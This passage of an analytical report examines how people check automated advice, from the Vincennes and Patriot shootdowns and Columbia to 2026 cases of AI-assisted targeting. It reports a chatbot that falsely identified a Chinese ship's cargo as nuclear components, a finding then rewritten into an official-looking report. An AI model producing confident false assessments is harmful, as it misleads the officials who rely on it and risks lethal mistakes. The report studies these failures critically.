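| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling; 7,800 |

The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on range and altitude over an internal voice circuit. The Navy had reserved the circuit for a few senior positions, but so many stations had joined it that people struggled to get a message across. The coordinator spoke in "every open spot", as he put it, because he feared the officers would forget the aircraft during the gun battle, and by the end he was yelling. The air-warfare adviser, sitting beside the captain, repeated the reports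 to him as fact.

This adviser had the correct altitude on a display directly in front of him. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser testified that he had no reason to doubt men he knew to be reliable. He also had too many tasks, because the ship's reorganised watch made him responsible for the air defence of both the ship and the whole force, and for talking to headquarters by radio. Fogarty concluded that this workload made it harder for him to judge the aircraft for himself.

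Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision. He said, surely correctly, that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, but he thought the adviser or the coordinator of air defence should have confirmed so important a report. To do so, they needed to check only one figure on a screen at arm's length.

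Investigators never fully explained why the coordinator reported a descent. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. The coordinator was convinced that he was watching an F-14 attack. The U.S. Department of Defense report also allows that he may simply have confused the figures for range and altitude, or given ranges that others took for altitudes. Range was falling throughout, so either mistake could have suggested a descent. Three other crew members supported his belief, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently.

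Cox has a different explanation. The airliner first had the track number 4474 on the *Vincennes*, and the linked computers then switched it to 4131, the number used by the frigate USS *Sides*. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 after the computer had given that number to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so he received a true report about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty had concluded that the track numbers were not mixed up, because no two aircraft shared 4131. This does not quite answer Cox, whose explanation depends on 4474.

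The inquiry's timeline gives Cox some support. It records that one operator selected the number 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the missile launch, when that number was assigned to something 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although the tapes recorded about 380. But several men also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Some of the testimony may therefore mix what people saw before the launch with what they saw after it.

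### The checks available on 3 July

Most of the evidence that persuaded Rogers would have looked the same whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings, but its pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and probably wasn't listening on the distress frequencies. The ship detected no radar signals typical of a fighter, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The aircraft was coming closer, as it had to on its way to Dubai. Altitude was more useful, because an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas climbs and an attacker might well descend, so an error in altitude could do more harm than an error in most of the other evidence.

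The ship's spoken warnings to the aircraft correctly gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, matching the ship's own data. Anyone who had written these numbers down in order would have seen that the aircraft was climbing. The people giving the warnings were reading from the system, while the captain was listening to a different circuit.

Commander David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, was 18 miles away and made a better check. He was tracking the same aircraft on his own radar, and he pointed his ship's missile radar at it to see whether it would react. A fighter would probably have a receiver that alerted its pilot, while an airliner would have none. The aircraft did not react, it gave no sign of a fighter's electronics, and it was climbing steadily, so Carlson judged it to be civilian. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, an Aegis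 cruiser, had a better picture than he did. According to Cox's account, the ship's Aegis system did have an excellent picture, but in practice Carlson was deferring to the people relaying its data.

Rogers also asked the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, for approval when the aircraft was 28 miles away. Less agreed and told him to warn it first. The U.S. Department of Defense report found that Less had no usable live data link, so he could not have checked what he was told. Two officers had now authorised the engagement, both relying on evidence from the same ship's crew. The second approval led to more warnings, but they did not help because the airliner's pilot was not listening.

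Whether the correct altitude would have saved Flight 655 is disputed. Crowe doubted that it would have settled whether the aircraft was a threat, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer system alone. Rogers had already held his fire once, at 20 miles, although he had permission to shoot and his adviser was asking him to. He still seems to have been undecided shortly before he fired, which makes Crist's view more plausible.

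The false report continued up the chain of command after the missiles had hit. That evening, the ship's written account again identified the aircraft as an F-14, descending at 7,800 feet. In his first public statement, Crowe said it had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared that statement with Fogarty's findings. When Crowe spoke, time was no longer short, but Washington still depended on the ship's summary. The tapes left the ship within two days, and only then could anyone outside it compare the summary with the data.

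### Patriot: trusting a machine that was wrong

Trusting the machine can also be fatal, so the *Vincennes* does not show that commanders should always do so. Patriot is an American air-defence system that classifies objects largely by how they fly and can engage them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot crew trusted the system, and their battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board.

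The British Board of Inquiry found that the system had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification queries, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had the authority to hold fire, but their screen showed a missile apparently coming straight for them, and they had very little time. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had done less to prepare them for false alarms.

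The crew had few independent sources of information. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider view of the airspace that other units had. Waiting might have been the best check, because the Board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But it is hard to ask people to wait when they think a missile is about to hit them, and waiting would have been fatal if the classification had been right.

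Less than two weeks later, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in the war and described its operation as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But the war in Iraq involved few enemy missiles and an enormous number of friendly flights.

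The ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft affects how likely a warning is to be right, even if the machine's accuracy stays the same. Suppose that a system recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If missiles and friendly aircraft are equally common, 99.9 per cent of its missile warnings are right. If there are 1,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, half are wrong. A crew that trained in exercises full of missiles would have good reason to trust the warnings there, but that trust would be misplaced in a war where friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles.

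The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. More control alone would have achieved little for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew could already refuse to fire. They needed evidence that distinguished an aircraft from a missile, and a few more seconds to use it. The *Vincennes* crew misreported correct information from their system, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted an incorrect classification from theirs. A general rule about how far to trust machines would have helped in one case and hurt in the other, but a quick, independent source of information could have helped in both. The two inquiries could only reconstruct how people decided whether to follow an automated recommendation, which later experiments measure.

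### Columbia: two weeks without a photograph

In 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. When the shuttle returned, hot gas entered the damaged wing, the shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died. The shuttle had spent more than two weeks in orbit after the foam strike, so lack of time cannot explain the loss.

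NASA's managers knew from film of the launch that foam had hit Columbia, but the film was too blurred to show the damage. The Mission Management Team had authority over the flight, and a group of engineers had the job of assessing the risk. The engineers used Crater, a model that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its makers had fitted it to tests with small projectiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the foam was far larger than anything in those tests.

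Crater predicted serious damage. The engineers discounted its result because the model had tended to overestimate damage in tests and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. This correction was reasonable for small fragments, but nobody knew whether it held for a large one. A model can err in either direction outside its tested range, so the engineers could no longer assume that Crater was overestimating the damage. The foam had also hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of a carbon composite and had no tiles.

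The engineers included some of their doubts in a slide presentation. The heading of the crucial slide emphasised that the test data indicated "conservatism", while a note in smaller type at the bottom said that the real piece of foam was much larger than the test pieces. The board criticised the slide and thought a senior manager could easily read it without realising that lives were at stake. The Mission Management Team then heard an even shorter oral summary, which said that the foam posed no danger to the flight.

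Unlike the valve's position at Three Mile Island, which the light had never shown, the decisive fact here was on the slide, and a reader who already knew what to look for could have found it. But the engineers had passed on their information in a form that made it look unimportant. Each later version was shorter and kept more of the conclusion than of the doubts about it.

Military satellites or telescopes might have provided an independent check by photographing the wing, and engineers asked for these images more than once. Managers asked whether there was a mandatory need for the images and ended the request when they heard of none. The engineers needed the images to find out whether the damage was serious, but they had to show that it was serious before they could get them. The board observed that NASA was in effect asking engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when it would normally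 ask them to prove that it was safe.

At the board's request, NASA later studied whether another shuttle could have reached the crew or astronauts could have patched the wing. It judged a rescue difficult but feasible and a repair very risky. The managers were unable to notice the problem, and by declining the photographs they gave up the chance to try either option. It remains uncertain whether good pictures would have allowed them to save the crew.

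### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced a comparable choice on the night of 26 September 1983. He was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that received warnings from satellites watching American missile bases. The system reported a missile launch, and then several more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

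A retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, made the false alarm public in the 1990s, but the account of Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews Petrov gave years after the event. He said he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so a handful made no sense. He also mistrusted the system because it was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He admitted that he had been far from certain. No published inquiry compares his testimony with recordings. Fogarty made that comparison for the *Vincennes* crew, whose memories proved unreliable within days.

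If Petrov's account is accurate, he used evidence from outside the warning system, namely his idea of how a nuclear war would start and the data from ground radars. The radars were a weak check at first because they could detect missiles only above the horizon, so in the first minutes they would have shown nothing even in a real attack.

Petrov had no authority to launch Soviet missiles, although popular accounts often describe him as the man who decided whether to do so. He reported to leaders who would have made that decision, and he sent them a conclusion, "false alarm", instead of his mixed evidence. This was the same kind of act as dropping the word "possible" on the *Vincennes*. Petrov's report turned out well because his conclusion was true. A safer arrangement would have given his superiors both the warning and the reasons to doubt it, although frightened leaders might have paid more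 attention to the warning.

### Accidents as failures of feedback

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed a way of analysing accidents that fits these cases well. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control, whereas traditional investigators look for a chain of events in which one failure causes the next. In Leveson's account, a controller, human or not, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a "process model", a picture of the process's state and how it will respond. An accident can happen when this picture is wrong, even if no part has broken and everyone has acted sensibly on what they believed.

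Her loops also stack. An operator controls a reactor, a manager controls the operators, and a regulator controls the company. At each level, commands go down and information comes back up. A person can therefore receive perfect feedback about the level just below and none about the physical process at the bottom. Less, for example, was in radio contact with the *Vincennes* but had no data on the aircraft.

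At Three Mile Island, the feedback about the relief valve was false because the indicator showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. On the *Vincennes*, the consoles showed accurate data, but the information that reached the captain was wrong. The Patriot system misidentified the Tornado, and its operators had to rely mostly on the system's screen to judge what the aircraft was. Feedback about the condition of *Columbia*'s wing was missing, and the managers who could have obtained it declined to.

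This approach helps investigators see where a repair could help. An investigator who draws the loop will notice that two people had to relay the altitude by voice before it reached the captain, and will recommend putting it on the large screen, while one who blames the air-warfare adviser will recommend a more careful adviser. Fogarty and Crowe both suggested putting altitude on the large screen. Fogarty recommended no punishment, and both men would have been less likely to think of the change if they had looked only for somebody to punish.

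Leveson's model gives less guidance on when a controller should disbelieve the feedback. The coordinator on the *Vincennes* and Petrov each acted on a firm belief that contradicted a machine, but only Petrov was right. A diagram drawn before either event would have shown the same thing, a person with a process model and a feedback channel that might be unreliable. The two men differed in the quality of their other evidence. Petrov had some reason to think that his satellites were untested and that the pattern of the attack was odd. The coordinator had a mistaken identification and was very afraid, and he probably didn't know that he was contradicting his display.

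The model is also so flexible that it could probably describe any accident. At Three Mile Island, an operator missed two lights that were correct, and even this counts as a feedback fault under the model because the information did not reach him. This flexibility makes the model useful as a checklist for finding weaknesses, but poor at predicting which of them will lead to an accident. Most control rooms and headquarters have some missing or delayed feedback, and most of them have no disaster in a given year.

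### What the inquiries leave out

Investigators choose their cases by the outcome. Investigators and historians studied four of these five cases because people died or a reactor core melted, and the fifth became famous because the world narrowly escaped a war. These cases therefore cannot show how often missing feedback leads to an accident.

Hindsight makes the decisive signal easier to see than it was at the time. A reader of Fogarty's report knows that altitude mattered, but Rogers heard the altitude reports along with others about gunboats, a jammed gun, a patrol aircraft and the movements of his own ships. Fogarty's team listed more than a dozen indications that influenced Rogers, most of them true. The same reader might find it obvious that the managers of *Columbia* should have asked for photographs, but to judge their decision, the reader would need to know how many other requests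 they had received on earlier flights and how many had proved unnecessary.

The *Vincennes* tapes are an excellent but incomplete record. They preserved what the radar measured and what many operators selected on their consoles, but technicians could not extract the console selections of the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, whose decisions mattered most. The U.S. Department of Defense report therefore cannot establish what these three looked at and relies on their testimony.

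Official inquiries may also be too lenient with their own institutions. Fogarty found no negligence, and his superiors praised Captain Rogers's judgment. Cox reports that the Navy at first withheld the fact that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters, and that other officers on the scene thought Rogers's aggressiveness had got him into trouble. If they were right, the false altitude report explains only the last minute of the disaster, and part of the remedy would have been to keep the ship out of a gun battle beneath a civilian air route.

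Accidents leave much more detailed records than ordinary successes do. According to Fogarty's report, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. One airliner followed a frigate's instructions exactly and nearly collided with another plane. This became known because air traffic controllers in Dubai made a formal protest. The figures do not show how often a crew mistook an airliner for a fighter, then looked again and corrected the mistake.

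## AI-assisted intelligence and targeting in Gaza and Iran

### The report on the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, an intelligence report led American officials to believe that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered that the identification was mistaken shortly before acting on it. CNN first reported the episode on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with it, and The Indian Express relays CNN's account in detail.

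A special operations analyst gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) about the ship, along with open information, including details from its cargo manifest, and asked what the material meant. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence only at that point, and then called off the operation.

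The report had the standard format and, according to Hindustan Times, officials treated it as regular intelligence. They had some reason to, because a report in that format normally means that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. But it would look the same if the analyst had left the weighing to a chatbot. Rewriting the finding made a guess look like an assessment without adding any information about the ship. Kasneci and Kasneci's term "uncertainty laundering" fits this step.

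Accounts of what stopped the operation differ slightly. In Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the preparations end when officials learn that AI had produced the claim. In The Indian Express, more experienced analysts check the underlying information and catch the mistake. Both may have happened, but only the analysts' check tests the claim, since a report written with a chatbot's help may be true and a person can misread a manifest without one. A record of where the report came from might have prompted officials to look sooner, but somebody would still have had to compare the report with the evidence. They had time for that because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding takes preparation, whereas Captain Rogers had only minutes on the *Vincennes*.

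Versions of the story differ even on who made the mistake. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Straits Times, attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while most other versions attribute it to the chatbot. The chatbot produced the wrong answer, but the analyst had the manifest to check it against and chose to pass it on.

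CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and another said that it "almost started a war". Outsiders can't check whether the report was false without knowing the cargo, and the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the intelligence, answered CNN's questions. CNN's account of the events is probably right in outline, because it is fairly specific and no official has publicly denied it.

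The same reporting gives some reason to think the episode was not unique. One source said that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools became common, though none of the sources gave a number. Other officials said that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster, and that there was no single standard for checking the tools' output.

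### The school in Minab

Nobody caught the mistake that led to the attack on Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds during lessons.

Reported death tolls for the airstrike on the school in Minab, Iran, differ. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, gives the count by Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and first responders: at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Lyngaas's CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026) attributes a figure of at least 168 children to Iranian state media. But *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from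 Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, gives 168 as the number of civilians killed. The total for all the dead may have been repeated as a total for children. Common Dreams, an American news site, gives at least 175 dead, and Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* gives more than 170. Both say most were children or schoolgirls.

President Trump at one point blamed Iran without offering evidence. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, though the government has not publicly accepted this. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the inquiry. It relies on officials who worked on the inquiry and more than two dozen other people, none of whom would give their names. They described a series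 of small failures, any of which somebody might have corrected.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances separating it from the base, apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Targeting staff worked from the main database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force.

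The military analyst's note, written seven years earlier, was accurate but did nothing to protect the school because it was in a different system. Someone approving targets in 2026 would have looked there only if they knew the system existed and suspected this site among hundreds. In the *Columbia* case, the engineers' doubt did reach managers on a slide.

### From the database to the missile

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's naval division was a high priority. They entered the Minab site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets.

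Maven is software made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, helps staff identify possible targets, and moves each one through the steps leading to a commander's decision. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to do this in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. In earlier conflicts, preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours. According to people involved in the inquiry, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes before the attack on Iran, and the Minab site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

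A target then passes through the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part. Maven now sits between the original intelligence and the later reviews. If the later reviewers relied on what Maven displayed, they were in effect several approvers reading one summary, and a lawyer who correctly applied the law to a "Revolutionary Guard facility" would still have reached the wrong answer. Imagery specialists should have been better placed to catch the error, because a recent picture would have shown a playground, but the investigators found that outdated imagery had also contributed to it.

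Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir's spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data.

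Palantir's denial is compatible with the officials' finding that some staff relied too much on Maven. Software can meet its contract's requirements while its users assume it performs a check that it does not. Those users would have taken the absence of a warning about Minab to mean that the entry had passed a check, when nobody had checked it. This is an understandable form of automation bias, because the screen looks the same in both cases. A plain list of what Maven did not check would have been more useful to Centcom's staff than a warning against trusting computers too much.

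Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but this does not show how many they miss. Whether they would have saved the school depends on what they compare. If they only compare entries in the same database, they will miss an outdated entry that agrees with the others. If they check entries against current satellite images or remarks stored elsewhere, they could provide the independent check that was missing.

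### The reviewers who were not asked

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams used to do something close to such a check. They mapped the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, estimated who was likely to be present, and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department cut these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. ProPublica's *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth “Defunded and Impeded” Efforts to Protect* reports a cut of the same size, and adds that the Pentagon's inspector general described the civilian protection work as largely "inactive".

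No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a separate decision to keep the teams out of planning and operations. Such reviews were never mandatory, though they had become routine in recent years.

A rough calculation shows how much the cuts alone could matter. The list for the first 24 hours had more than 1,000 targets. If each of 1,000 targets takes half an hour to review, ten people need 50 hours each, or one long working week. One person needs 500 hours, or about three months of ordinary working weeks. The half-hour is an assumption, but one person would need ten times as long as ten people whatever the review time.

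Bloomberg's account does not establish whether a review would have raised questions about the school. Still, of all the missed opportunities, a review looks the most likely to have worked. A reviewer mapping a target's civilian surroundings starts from what is on the ground rather than the target's label, and this school operated openly.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime and said the failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment. Because the mission judged what the military as a whole could have done, its finding leaves open what any particular officer could have known.

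### Whether AI chose the school

No published report shows that AI selected the school. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. House Democrats led by Sara Jacobs asked Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Mehr quotes a US senator who said she had no reason to believe that AI was involved in any targeting in Iran, but wanted to know for certain. Other reporting contradicts her. Lyngaas cites several sources who said that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders in this war.

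The wrong classification was years old, and planners working from a paper list could have copied it just as easily. AI may still have contributed by letting a small staff process a very long list quickly, and by giving some of them the impression that somebody or something had already checked it for errors. Just Security puts the number of targets selected in the first 24 hours at ten times what the military could process before Maven. A slower staff would have had to choose fewer targets and might have left out the school, but they might also have kept it because the Guard's navy was a priority. The available facts don't show which would have happened.

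Just Security also mentions recent reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated information. If that is right, part of the diagnosis changes. The 2019 note suggests that the people approving targets lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the remedy would be to connect the two systems. Commanders who saw warnings and went ahead had access to the information and disregarded it, so more information might have made no difference. Both could be true, because different people may have known different things. Who knew what is an important question for the full report to answer.

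### Lavender

The dispute over how carefully people check machine-generated targets predates the war with Iran. On 3 April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender marked large numbers of men as suspected militants, and that officers often took only seconds to approve one as a target. The Israeli military rejected this description, saying that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

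In both accounts a person approves every target, but the accounts differ on what that person does. In a few seconds, someone can read a name and a score but cannot check where the score came from or compare it with other evidence. If Abraham's sources are right, the approvals were rubber-stamping in the strict sense. If the military is right, the analysts checked the targets independently, and the speed of a final signature matters little. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and which files they opened could settle the matter, but the Israeli military has not published any.

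Outsiders lack even more basic facts. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, Brianna Rosen lists questions the public can't answer about AI in Gaza, starting with which systems Israel uses for targeting and how it developed them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the organisation has documented Israel's use of automated tools there. This documentation supports the claim that such tools exist, but does not establish how thoroughly officers reviewed their output. Abraham's account is important testimony from people who say they did the work, but it remains contested.

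### What "humans make decisions" covers

The official American position is that AI does not decide whom to kill. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026. Based on everything published so far, this is true of Minab. It is also true of the Chinese ship, where people decided to launch the aircraft and then to call off the boarding. But Hegseth was describing formal authority, while Jacobs and her colleagues had asked whether a person had verified that the target matched its description in the database.

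According to Lyngaas, American law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain the military may use AI. The best-known Pentagon policy in this area, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive concerns what a weapon does. The cruise missile at Minab flew where people had sent it, and the error was in the target list.

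Some legislators want to close this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The extension would at least bring target lists under the directive. But a requirement for "appropriate" judgment does not specify what evidence the person judging must have, so a planner could comply while reading an outdated entry.

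Witnesses made a similar point on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their argument that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, and that the presence of an approval button does not demonstrate it. The witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* include academics, policy researchers, and staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which campaign on the subject. Their testimony was argument rather than measurement, but accepting it does not require sharing their politics, because in the cases of both the ship and the school, people with full power to refuse were working from a false description.

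One of CNN's sources, who was familiar with military policy, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. A human was in the loop when a Patriot crew shot down a British jet in 2003.

### The case for speed

The military has serious reasons for wanting to decide faster. Officers often describe combat using American colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). The side that completes the loop sooner can act before its opponent understands the situation. A missile launcher that an analyst correctly identified an hour ago may have since moved or fired. Time spent checking can also lead to deaths, though nobody will attribute them to a careful reviewer.

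A war against a powerful state would increase the pressure to review targets quickly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be very different. Staff who could spend days studying one house in a counter-insurgency could not do the same for thousands of targets in a week. If the enemy also uses AI, a side that insists on slow review might lose the means to protect anyone.

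The argument from speed is much stronger for mobile targets than for fixed ones. A launcher on a lorry has to be found and attacked quickly. The school in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and anyone could have compared the database entry with a current photograph long before the war. Most checking of fixed targets can happen in peacetime, so striking them quickly on the first day does not require checking them quickly. Keeping the list of buildings up to date would take staff and money, and some sites would change again before a war began, but it would not delay the strikes.

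Faster software could also leave people more time to check targets. If Maven saves a planning staff several hours of moving data between systems, a commander can use those hours for verification or for more targets. According to Bloomberg's sources, the order for an overwhelming assault left less time for finalising targets. The software made the long list possible, but people set its length and deadline. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the current approach to AI as sprinting with scissors. Measuring how much worse people check when they hurry would take experiments, since there is no slower case to compare with either the ship or the school.

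### Secrecy and the missing count

The Pentagon's report on Minab might resolve some of these disputes, but it has not been made public. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, October 2026) carried Bloomberg's report that advisers to Hegseth intended to delay the release until after the congressional elections. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. The House defence bill would require the department to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This may achieve little if the department can decide when the report is complete.

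Until then, readers depend on sources who choose what to disclose. Bloomberg's sources on the inquiry said they faced limits on what they could share. Anonymous officials may also have reasons to stress one explanation, such as the software if they helped plan the strikes, or the cuts if they lost jobs in civilian protection. Palantir has a commercial interest in others being responsible for the quality of the data. The satellite images of the school and its painted walls are firmer evidence because anyone can buy them.

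Even the full report would probably not show how well human review of targets works in general. If the first day's list originally contained 50 wrong sites and reviewers removed 49 of them, they would have caught 98 per cent of the errors, and Minab would be a terrible exception. If the school was the only wrong site, they caught none. The public record fits both cases equally well, because no one has published how many targets reviewers rejected, or why. Most reviewers who remove a wrong target have no reason to tell a journalist, and the Chinese ship is known only because four people talked about a mistake that officials caught.

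## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make the human part of the work harder. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something unusual goes wrong. Running a plant by hand keeps an operator in practice and aware of the plant's state. If she only watches, she gets out of practice, so a formerly experienced operator may have become inexperienced by the time she has to take over. Yet taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong.

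The knowledge needed to diagnose faults fades in the same way, because people acquire it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance in which highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an operator with perfect attention may be unable to check the machine. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator can judge only whether the decisions seem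 acceptable, using the same judgment that the company thought inadequate.

Most experimenters study inattentive operators, who overlook evidence in front of them, rather than operators whose task is impossible because they have no evidence they can use. The experimenters give participants access to correct information, because otherwise following the machine could hardly count as a mistake.

### Errors with accurate instruments in view

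*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

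The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six, it gave no instruction, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these misses *errors of omission*. On the other six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Following such an instruction is an *error of commission*. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six; only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

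These students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, an underestimate of its true accuracy, which was 94 per cent both for announcing events and for giving instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the two groups should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better over the whole task. The table gives the average number of correct responses. Skitka's report does not include the figure for the last six events without the aid, but it follows from her totals.

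| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
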